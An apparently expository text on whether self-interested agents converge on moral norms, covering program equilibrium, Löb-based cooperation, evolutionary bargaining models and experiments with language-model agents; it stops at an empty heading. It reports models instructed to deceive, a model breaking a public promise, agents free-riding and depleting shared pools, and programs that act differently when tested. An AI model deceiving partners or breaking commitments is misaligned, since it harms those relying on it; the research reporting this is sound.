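*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be fully transparent to one another, as humans cannot. Peter Danielson used this transparency to test Gauthier's theory in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote simple programs that could inspect one another's code and ran tournaments in which they played the prisoner's dilemma. His *conditional cooperator*, modelled on the constrained maximiser, cooperates with any player that would cooperate with it.

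Programs also remove much of the worry about dispositions, because if Selma must submit a program that will decide for her, she cannot reconsider later. But if each program tries to predict the other by running its code, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes.

Comparing code avoids this. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. A program usually called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and, with Gauthier's payoffs, get 2/3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the first player gets at most 1/3, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

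Such cooperation is fragile. Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, is enough to make two programs of this kind defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues wanted programs that would respond to what an opponent does, however its code is written. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms of arithmetic prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that are certain to cooperate back.

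It is harder to see what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues give a proof, first found by Vladimir Slepnev, that they cooperate:

1. Call the programs F1 and F2. Let A be the statement "F1 cooperates with F2" and B the statement "F2 cooperates with F1".
2. F1 cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if B has a proof, A is true. In the same way, if A has a proof, B is true. Both facts follow from the code, and arithmetic can prove them.
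3. Now take the combined statement "A and B". If it has a proof, then A has a proof and B has a proof, so by step 2 both are true. Arithmetic can therefore prove the sentence "if 'A and B' has a proof, then A and B are true".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation. If a system of this kind can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. So arithmetic proves "A and B".
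5. Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

A consistent system can prove the sentence "if S has a proof, then S is true" only when it can also prove S itself. This result, Löb's theorem, is surprising because the sentence looks trivial. The argument also works for programs that search only through proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough.

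A program's default move matters a great deal. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of FairBot with limited search and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Although CupodBot cooperates by default, two CupodBots defect against each other, because the five steps work just as well with "cooperates" and "defects" swapped. CupodBot also loses to FairBot. Swapping the two moves throughout turns either program into the other, so they must make opposite moves, and FairBot must be the one that defects because nobody can exploit it.

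Barasz and colleagues did not think they had shown that intelligent agents will cooperate, because their setting is artificial, above all in letting programs exchange their code with perfect reliability. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption. Their programs get only a signal about which of eight programs they face, and cooperate if the opponent is likely enough to be one they would cooperate with. A signal's transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent that it removes. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required more confidence needed more transparency, and those that required certainty needed full transparency. Cooperation in this model therefore depends on readability passing a threshold,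 as it does under Gauthier's condition.

They also proved that the kind of information a signal reveals matters as much as the amount. If players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an opponent's program in advance doesn't protect a player if the program can distinguish the test from the real encounter.

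### Language models as players and readers

Proofs about another program's behaviour are rarely practical outside such simple cases, but language models can read code and judge what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested this ability by giving models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code.

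They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and before writing a new program, each copy saw the one its opponent had used in the previous stage. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. The honest copies lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

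Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used these payoffs to simulate populations in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on honest players or on deceivers, depending on the starting mix. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over. These results only weakly support convergence on cooperation. The programs' ability to read each other's code may not explain the cooperation that did occur, because each program played ten rounds at a time, and the programs soon stopped examining the opponent's code and reacted to its past moves instead. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also had language models rewrite their programs in response to an opponent's code, but in games where the players mainly need to coordinate.

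Agents may know much less about each other than their full code. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without this information, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change complete by 80%. The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely out of self-interest, since a similar player would probably make the same choice.

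The other three models show how unreliable this is. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, GPT-4o chose roughly at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but not at all at 100%. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. An agent that trusts a meaningless signal is easy to fool, so in Gauthier's terms it has a high q.

### What happens to unconditional cooperators

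Conditional cooperators restrain themselves so that others will cooperate with them. That gives them no reason to restrain themselves towards someone who will cooperate whatever they do. Danielson built a player, the *reciprocal cooperator*, that cooperates only when the other player's cooperation depends on its own. The table gives the payoffs of the reciprocal and conditional cooperators on Gauthier's scale.

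| Opponent | Conditional cooperator gets | Reciprocal cooperator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2/3 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Unconditional defector | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than Gauthier's agent, and it does better when there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. Danielson concluded that rational agents would adopt its policy over Gauthier's.

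Barasz and colleagues reached the same result with proofs. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. They considered this a flaw, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests, so they all cooperate with one another. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot exploits it by defecting.

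Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could have made you much sicker, but viruses don't do that, so it is in effect a CooperateBot. Nobody thinks you owe it a chance to spread in return. The example is convincing because nobody cares what happens to a virus. Barasz and colleagues note that if you cared about viruses as much as about your healthy friends, the payoffs would change and you would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. That leaves a person who is too trusting or too weak to retaliate in the same position as the virus, unless someone cares about her.

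Better readability makes her position worse if it helps exploiters find her. It can also protect her if the agents around her are more like FairBot than PrudentBot. In the simulations that Duclaux and colleagues ran with full transparency, most populations ended as a mixture that included both FairBot-like programs and unconditional cooperators. Several kinds of exploiter could invade a population of only unconditional cooperators. In the mixtures, the conditional programs made exploitation unprofitable, which allowed the unconditional cooperators to survive as a side effect.

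In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) studied deliberate protection. One player, the dictator, holds 60 units and either shares them equally or takes everything, and the other player makes no choice. The strategies are short texts, and a language model reads both players' texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. Generous, which always shares, came eighth with 48.1, and Selfish, which always takes, came last with 40.4.

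Two of the top three strategies treat Generous differently. Cooperation Coalition takes from it because sharing with exploiters helps them survive. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator, so it shares with Generous and takes from Cooperation Coalition. Because Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. Exploiting generous players is therefore worthwhile only if they outnumber protectors by more than about five to one.

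Glass then simulated 2,000 populations that started with different mixtures of strategies and in which successful strategies spread quickly. Generous all but disappeared in about 80% of them. In the other 20%, it survived alongside Chivalry and made up about a sixth of the population. When Glass assumed that some of the people choosing strategies cared about everyone's total welfare, this second outcome became less stable, and it disappeared once such people made up about 11% of those choosing. The two outcomes produce almost the same total welfare, so someone who cares only about the total has little reason to prefer the one in which Generous survives.

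Even Generous has something to give, since it gets its turn as dictator, whereas the powerless would only ever be recipients. A protective strategy could cover them too, by sharing only with players who would share with someone who can never share back. If enough players used such a strategy, they could enforce the rule on one another, because each has something the others want. But a group of capable players who all took from the powerless and shared among themselves would do slightly better, and no member would gain by being the first to protect the powerless.

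## Norms that grow from repeated dealings

Selma could gain by cheating George because she was about to move away. If they were going to be neighbours for years, she would also have to think about next year's harvest, and George could rely on her without being able to read her character. Gauthier wanted a reason to keep agreements even in a single encounter. *Morals by Convention* (Chiotis 2012) builds on repeated dealings instead, partly because Gauthier did not explain how people become constrained maximisers. On this account, people who keep meeting develop conventions that let them know what to expect from one another.

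### Why a long future makes cheating costly

Suppose Bill and Rose face their choice about the caps every week, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let w be the weight Bill gives to a point next week compared with a point this week. It reflects both his patience and the chance that they will face the choice again. If he is perfectly patient but each week there is a 10% chance that one of them leaves town, w is 0.9.

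Rose gives her cap every week until Bill keeps his. After that she never gives again. Bill can expect these totals:

always giving: 3 + 3w + 3w² + ... = 3/(1 − w)

keeping from now on: 5 + w + w² + ... = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Giving is at least as good for him if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which requires w to be at least 1/2. By cheating he gains 2 points this week and loses 2 in every later week, and at w = 1/2 the later losses are worth exactly 2 points today. If Rose and Bill both follow this policy, neither can gain by abandoning it, so they cooperate without a binding promise, a court or any affection for each other. The threat is also credible, unlike Ada's threat to burn Ben's barn, because once Bill has cheated and each expects the other to keep, neither can do better than to keep.

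The calculation fails if they know which week will be the last. Neither has a reason to give anything that week, so neither can lose anything by cheating the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. The calculation also fails if Rose can't tell what Bill did, because Bill then has no retaliation to fear, like Plato's shepherd with the ring of invisibility.

Under permanent retaliation, one misunderstanding can end cooperation for good. The political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better strategies by inviting researchers to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same four payoffs. The winner among the 14 entries was *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. As he explained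 in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in a match. It won overall because it did well with many different partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against one another.

Tit for tat needs a longer future than permanent retaliation to deter cheating. A cheat can take 5 points, cooperate for 0 in the next round while the other player retaliates, and then take 5 again. This beats steady cooperation unless w is at least 2/3. An accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players also lowers their payoffs, because they then take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

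Axelrod used tit for tat to explain the informal truces of the First World War, when soldiers in opposing trenches often avoided shooting to kill except in retaliation. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, doubt that these soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma, since they had nothing obvious to gain by shooting first. They argue that a strategy's success in a tournament can explain human behaviour only if people have often faced situations with the same structure. So the tournaments are good evidence that conditional cooperation can succeed, but weaker evidence that people came to practise it because it succeeded in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

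### Almost any division can last

Now suppose Bill announces different terms. Rose must give her cap every week, but he will give his only every other week, and if she ever refuses, he will never give again. Bill would average 4 points a week and Rose 1.5, which is still better for her than 1 point a week. If w is 0.85 or more, she does best to accept. If Rose would also stop giving as soon as Bill broke these terms, they are an equilibrium, just as equal terms are.

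The *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, generalizes this. If the players could reach certain average payoffs through some pattern of play, each player gets more than the others could hold her down to, and everyone gives the future enough weight, then some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those payoffs. In the cap game, the others can hold a player down to 1 point, which is also the disagreement point. So Rose could end up with anything between 1 point a week and about 4.3, depending on which equilibrium she and Bill reach.

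The outcome can be even worse when one party can do damage. If Ada can wreck Ben's crop every year, a lasting arrangement could leave him worse off than if they had left each other alone. Threat advantage therefore persists in repeated dealings, and the theorem has nothing like Gauthier's proviso to remove it.

Repetition gives self-interested agents a reason to keep whatever rules they have, which supports part of the convergence claim, but it doesn't determine what those rules are. Chiotis expects the most efficient conventions to prevail. That would exclude some wasteful conventions but not Bill's terms, because no other arrangement would be better for both parties. Real people may also disagree about which rules to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that if the parties to a social contract resembled real people, they might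 agree that several contracts were better than none and still rank them differently.

### Fairness as a way of choosing

The economist Ken Binmore used the folk theorem to explain what fairness is for. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he treats a society's social contract as an equilibrium of the repeated game its members play. Nobody outside the society can enforce the contract, and judges and police officers are players too, so an arrangement lasts only if everyone has reason to go along with it. Many arrangements meet this condition. Binmore thinks fairness norms evolved because they let groups settle on one without a fight, which would have given them an advantage over groups that could not. These norms resemble the convention of driving on one side of the road, except that people care which arrangement is chosen.

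Binmore believes that these norms share a structure, which Rawls came close to describing with his veil of ignorance. He traces this structure to food sharing among hunters. A hunter who makes a kill today doesn't know who will be lucky tomorrow, so he has a selfish reason to support a rule that he would accept without knowing whether he will be lucky or unlucky. To apply such a rule, people also need a way to weigh one person's gains against another's. Binmore holds that each culture has its own standard for this, which changes over time.

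In Binmore's theory, people can use a fairness norm only to choose among equilibria, so it cannot help anyone the strong would do better to ignore. His parties compare any new contract with the rules they already live under. If those rules came from conquest, the conquerors start with an advantage that Gauthier's proviso would have removed.

Binmore also argued that the standard of comparison adapts to power. If people settle the same kind of dispute for long enough, what they consider fair drifts towards what they would have got by hard bargaining, which he identifies with Nash's solution. When Ada can seize goods worth 40, Nash's solution gives her 70 and Ben 30, and both might eventually consider 70 her fair share. Fairness would then affect outcomes independently of power mainly when people apply old standards to a new problem.

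I find this a believable account of how many societies have come to regard their inequalities as just. It is also a reason to separate the claim that agents would converge on norms from the claim that those norms are justified. Binmore was content to explain morality without justifying it, but a contractarian who wants to show that the resulting norms are genuine moral norms must also justify them.

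### Dividing a cake

Binmore assumes that groups reach a fairness norm. Evolutionary models can test whether a population would reach equal shares if none of its members cared about fairness. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms begins with two people dividing a chocolate cake that neither has any special claim to. Each demands a share without knowing what the other has demanded. As with Claudia and Laura's wine, each gets that share if the two demands are compatible. If they aren't, both get nothing.

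In a simple version, members of a large population meet at random, and each always demands 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of the cake. Demands that yield more than the average become more common, because successful people have more children or because others imitate them. A population in which everyone demands 1/2 is stable, since a newcomer who demanded 1/3 would get only 1/3 and one who demanded 2/3 would get nothing.

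There is another stable state, and it is unfair. Suppose nobody demands 1/2, and let g be the share of the population that demands 2/3. The modest players always get their 1/3, while the greedy ones get paid only when they meet a modest player:

modest: 1/3

greedy: (1 − g) × 2/3

These are equal when g is 1/2. If more than half the players are greedy, they meet one another too often and their numbers fall, but if fewer are, they do better than the modest players and their numbers rise. A newcomer who demanded 1/2 would get it only from the modest half of the population, for an average of 1/4, and so would die out. Nobody can do better by changing their demand alone, yet everyone averages 1/3 of a cake, compared with 1/2 in a fair population, because a third of all the cake goes to waste.

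Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, measured how often populations fall into such traps. They ran a finer version of the game from 100,000 random starting points, with people dividing ten dimes and free to demand any number of them.

| Final demands in the population | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, the others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, the others 7 | 8,801 |
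| Some demand 2, the others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, the others 9 | 38 |

The share of runs ending in equal division stayed between 57% and 63% across larger and smaller units. These figures describe the model, not the odds that a real society will be fair, since real societies don't start from a random mix of demands. But they suggest that when people's positions are identical, equal division is the most likely single outcome and extreme inequality is rare.

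Occasional experiments or mistakes would help in the very long run. The economist Peyton Young proved that as such deviations become rarer, the share of time a population spends at equal division approaches 100%. This did not much reassure Alexander and Skyrms. They calculated that in a population of 10,000 where some demand 4 and the others 6, 1,334 of the players demanding 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same moment for the population to escape this unequal split.

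### Meeting one's own kind

Skyrms found that the trap nearly disappears if people tend to meet others who make the same demand. Let e measure this tendency, so that a person whose demand is made by a share p of the population meets someone with the same demand with probability p + e(1 − p). At e = 0 people meet at random, and at e = 1 they meet only others who make the same demand.

A small correlation e is enough to upset the mix of greedy and modest players. Greedy players now meet one another more often, so they break even only if modest players make up 1/(2(1 − e)) of the population, which is more than half. A few newcomers who demand 1/2 benefit from the larger share of modest players and from meeting one another fairly often. Their average payoff is 1/4 + e/2, which is more than 1/3 when e is above 1/6. This fits Skyrms's result that when e is 0.2, practically every mixed population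 ends up dividing the cake equally. D'Arms and colleagues got the same result with their own model.

D'Arms and colleagues objected, however, that Skyrms had no good reason to assume that everyone tends to meet their own kind. Modest players get 1/3 from anybody, so they don't care whom they meet. Greedy players get nothing from one another and would rather stay apart. Only players who demand 1/2 have a reason to seek each other out. When D'Arms and colleagues gave only those players the tendency, still at 0.2, the unfair state became stable again. When they also let greedy players avoid one another to the same degree, the set of starting points that led to the unfair state grew by about 67%.

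Dealing with neighbours may be a better reason to expect such patterns. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each divided ten dimes with each of her eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. More than 99.5% of the runs ended in equal division, after an average of about 16 generations. In the runs that didn't, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players had started out demanding five dimes. When each player instead had eight random partners every generation, the share of runs ending in equal division fell to about 68%, so the higher figure was due to the neighbourhoods rather than the imitation rule.

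Equal division spreads outward from a patch of fair players. A fair player just inside the patch has eight fair neighbours and earns 40 dimes. A greedy player just outside it who demands 6 gets nothing from his three fair neighbours and at most 30 dimes from the other five. The players along the border therefore copy the fair ones.

Learning can also help. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell simulated pairs who divided a resource 50 times, each choosing the best reply to what the other had demanded so far. Selfish pairs settled on equal shares in about 82% of runs. Torsell then added players who dislike a division more the larger the gap between the two shares. These players ended up with more of the resource than selfish players did, whichever type they were paired with. They rarely settled for the small share, and when paired with each other they agreed sooner and so wasted less.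 Because they earned more, they would eventually replace the selfish players.

Torsell's result is encouraging for contractarians who worry that their theory has no room for moral feeling. Competition can favour agents who really mind unequal shares, at least between themselves and a partner. But in this model both partners can make the same demands, and both get nothing if their demands clash.

### Smaller groups

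People often differ in visible ways, so they can demand more from some than from others. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, divided a population into two groups that differed only in their label. Members could demand 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10 and could make different demands of their own group and the other one. When the groups were the same size, they settled on equal shares with each other in nearly 60% of runs, and each group got the larger share in half of the rest. When one group made up only 1% of the population, it ended up with 4 units to the majority's 6 in about 62% of runs, and with the larger share in fewer than 7%.

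The difference arises because the groups learn about each other at different speeds, not because anyone in the model is prejudiced. If one group makes up 20% of the population and people meet at random, 80% of its members' dealings are with the majority, while only 20% of the majority's dealings are with the minority. Members of the minority therefore have more to gain by adapting to the other group, so they adapt faster.

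Adapting quickly is a disadvantage if the first thing to learn is to ask for less. The table below shows the average earnings from each of the three demands when the other side is equally likely to make any of them.

| Possible demands | Low demand earns | Equal demand earns | High demand earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 3, 5 or 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 2, 5 or 8 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

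In the first row, asking for 4 is safe because it always succeeds. Minority members learn this first, and the majority then learns that it can ask for 6. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) compares the majority to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window and can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

The last row of the table suggests that the advantage should pass to the other group when the low demand is very low, because a high demand then earns more than a low one. O'Connor found this with a different kind of model, in which each agent remembers its latest encounters and chooses the best reply to them. The minority tended to lose out when the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, and had a slight advantage when it was 1 or 2. The effect was strongest at 4.5, where the larger group was almost certain to get the bigger share if the minority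 was small enough. But the groups also have the least to gain or lose in that case, since the shares are 5.5 and 4.5.

Larger inequalities become likely when the model includes some realistic features. O'Connor let agents start with some suspicion of strangers, so they might make a high demand the first time they met someone from the other group. With a majority of 90% and a low demand of 3, the chance that the majority would end up with 7 units rose from 20% to about 85% as suspicion increased. Existing discrimination had a similar effect, because the minority quickly adapted to it. So did caution about risk, which makes a small but certain share more attractive. O'Connor cites evidence that people with fewer assets are more cautious, so a minority that is already poor would end up even worse off.

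Bruner's results depend on the details of the model. The effect disappeared when the same proportion of each group revised its behaviour every round, regardless of how much its members stood to gain. In a different game, where two groups want to meet but prefer different places, a minority of 5% got its favourite place in over 64% of runs. Bruner concludes that being outnumbered can be enough to put a minority at a disadvantage, but doesn't claim that this explains most real cases. There is also some evidence from people. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* reports an experiment in which 112 participants, in 14 trials, played a repeated bargaining game in groups of different sizes, and members of the smaller groups received less.

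These models pose a problem for the justification claim. The norm that gives the majority a larger share is stable among rational agents, and both sides do better under it than with no agreement. But the majority gets more because it is larger, and hardly anyone thinks that this entitles its members to more. A contractarian could reply that hypothetical bargainers would choose a different norm, but then the justification would no longer come from the norms that agents actually reach.

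### Weaker fallbacks

Groups can also differ in what they get when bargaining fails. Suppose the possible demands are again 4, 5 and 6, but one side gets 3 units if the demands clash, while the other still gets nothing. Against a partner equally likely to make any of the three demands, the weaker side does best by asking for 4, as before. The stronger side now averages 4.3 by asking for 5, compared with 4 from either of the other demands, because it loses less in a clash. It can therefore keep asking for 5 while the weaker side settles on 4, and afterwards it can learn to ask for 6.

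In *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, Bruner and O'Connor (2016) studied this kind of inequality between academics who work together. In their models, the less powerful partner can end up with worse terms when the other is already more successful, has less to lose if the project fails, or can do better by working alone.

Bruner (2020), in *Nash, bargaining and evolution*, found that when the parties' positions differ, evolution tends strongly towards Nash's solution, which still gives the weaker side a share. If two parties can divide 10 units in any way they like and have fallbacks of 3 and 0, each gets its fallback plus half of the remaining 7 units, which comes to 6.5 and 3.5. Bruner's finding fits Binmore's expectation that norms will come to reflect bargaining power. It also shows that equal division was a special case, which matched Nash's solution only because the parties dividing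 the cake had the same fallback.

People are more generous to the weaker side than these models predict. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their fallbacks. In about a quarter of cases, one person's fallback was worth more than half of what they were dividing, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Participants still took less advantage of strong positions than theory predicts. Perhaps they applied a norm of equal shares learned elsewhere, as Binmore would expect when people face an unfamiliar problem. The norm might not last if the same people bargained from the same unequal positions for years.

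The theory and the simulations together make a good case that self-interested agents who keep meeting will develop stable norms. The case that those norms will be fair is much weaker, and it applies mostly to groups of similar size, with similar fallback options and similar chances of meeting one another. Competing agents that differ greatly in strength could converge on a norm that is as stable as any in these models but divides their gains very unequally.

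Even the weakest party in these models can deny her partner a deal. If a member of a 1% minority demands too much, her partner gets nothing, or only his fallback, so he has to take her demand into account. The powerless can't impose such a loss on anyone, so repeated dealings give the strong no reason to share with them, unless third parties would stop cooperating with those who neglect them.

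## What language-model agents do when they must share or compete

The agents in these evolutionary models follow fixed strategies or simple learning rules. Language models bring habits learned from human writing and can negotiate in words, so experimenters can watch them make bargains and then keep or break them.

### Contracts between unequal players

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate contracts in a board game. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a small board and pay a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Red starts with red chips, Blue starts with blue chips, and each also has two green chips, so either may need the other's help. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude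 Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards, mostly once per board for each type of contract. The researchers prompted the models to pursue their own score.

Players without a contract could only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. They failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Both players reached the goal in 60% of games without a contract, and in 79% when they could negotiate one that software carried out. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each move, did not help. Players with one of these often decided they didn't need to trade further, even when the contract covered too few squares to reach the goal.

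On half of the boards, Red could finish alone and Blue could not. Without a deal, Red would score 70 points and Blue would score 0; these scores were their disagreement points. Together they could score 140, so a self-interested Red should have helped only if it would end up with more than 70. Contracts enforced by software raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Both players beat their disagreement points in only 6% of these games. Blue therefore did well mostly because Red did not demand a benefit in return for its help. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models overlooked better terms and settled for balanced ones.

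Red bargained harder when it could see its advantage. In contracts about points, GPT-4.1 playing Red secured a net 12.9 points when it could see Blue's position and 5.1 when it couldn't. A more capable opponent might not give Blue such good terms.

### A shared pool, with and without a king

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), groups of language models managed a shared resource such as a fishery, and most groups used it up. Several newer models do better, at least among equals. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave four copies of a model a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Each copy could take up to $30 a round, and whatever they left doubled, up to $120, so the four could take a total of $60 each round without shrinking the pool. Of the six models in the main comparison, five, including GPT-5 and o3, preserved the pool in all five runs. The sixth, o4-mini, preserved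 it in two.

Borah then made one agent a king, who moved after three peasants and could take everything they left. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted fell by 73%. With GPT-5, the pool lasted fewer than four rounds on average. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took 96% of what the peasants left, and the pool collapsed in the first round.

These kings also hurt themselves. Each dollar taken is worth a third of a point to whoever takes it, and each dollar left in the pool is worth a quarter of a point to everyone. Suppose the peasants take $15 each and leave $75. If the king takes it all, he gets 25 points. If he takes $15, he gets 20 points and can get 20 again in every later round. Taking it all gains him 5 points now but loses him 20 in each later round. In a separate test, all six models in the main comparison chose the policy with the higher long-run payoff at least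 92% of the time, so they could identify the better policy but often didn't follow it.

GPT-4o's king preserved the pool in every run. In the runs that Borah illustrates, GPT-4o's and o3's kings took little until the last round and then took a large share. The theory of repeated games predicts this behavior from a selfish player who knows when the game will end, and the peasants benefit from such a king only while he needs the pool to last.

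Public promises don't reliably restrain newer models either. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all broke them. In one fishing game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 promised to catch nothing, then caught five fish because the others had caught none and the lake could bear a catch of nine. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested newer small models in a version of the 2024 game that let agents govern themselves. Groups of GPT-5.4 Mini lasted about ten rounds on average in one condition and seven in two others, where no agent survived.

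### Better reasoning and free-riding

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a 15-round game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, so with all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

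Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-mini and o1-preview, averaged only 5.4 and 9.2 tokens, and each gave five or fewer in more than half of its decisions. Most models played five games, but o1-preview played only one. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

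One of Llama's explanations was that contributing everything would maximise the fund's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That is a mistake unless rewards from the others make up the loss. o1-mini correctly calculated that giving nothing would earn the most in a group without punishment. Some of the older models' cooperation may therefore rest on errors that better reasoning removes, whereas contractarians need agents to cooperate even when they calculate their payoffs correctly. Punishment could have made contributing worthwhile, but Llama's agents handed out only about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards, while people handed out 166.

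Reasoning models sometimes cooperate rather than free-ride. o3 preserved the shared pool in all of Borah's games among equals, where restraint can benefit a player in later rounds. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. This makes sense if better reasoners follow their incentives more closely, since incentives favour cooperation only in some games.

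### When successful strategies spread

Competition can also affect a whole population of agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. They instructed the models to make some strategies selfish and to design others to benefit the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and instructions earned more. The table gives averages over 100 runs for each game and group size. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

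| Game | Group size | Users with group-minded instructions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common good | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Group size matters partly because contributors get less back in larger groups. In the first game, a contribution returns half its value to the giver in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, whose high earnings lead others to copy them. Players see only how many others cooperated, so they can't single out a cheat, which removes tit for tat's main protection.

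Agents who know one another may fare better. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-mini to simulate a band of hunter-gatherers. Each run began with two agents of each of four types: selfish, devoted to kin, helpful to those who reciprocate, and helpful to everyone. Agents could talk, hunt together, share food, rob and fight, and children inherited their parents' type. Selfish agents survived to the end in 4 of 20 runs, reciprocators in 10, and universal helpers in 12. When agents couldn't see one another's types, universal helpers survived in all four runs, partly because reciprocators sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to help them.

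Part of this result comes from how the simulation defines selfishness, so it is weaker evidence for convergence than it appears. Selfish agents don't feed their children, who start life weak and usually need food from their parents, so selfish families would struggle even if nobody punished selfishness. Altruism doesn't guarantee survival. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), some groups that started out altruistic harvested too little and starved.

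### Habits from text or responses to incentives

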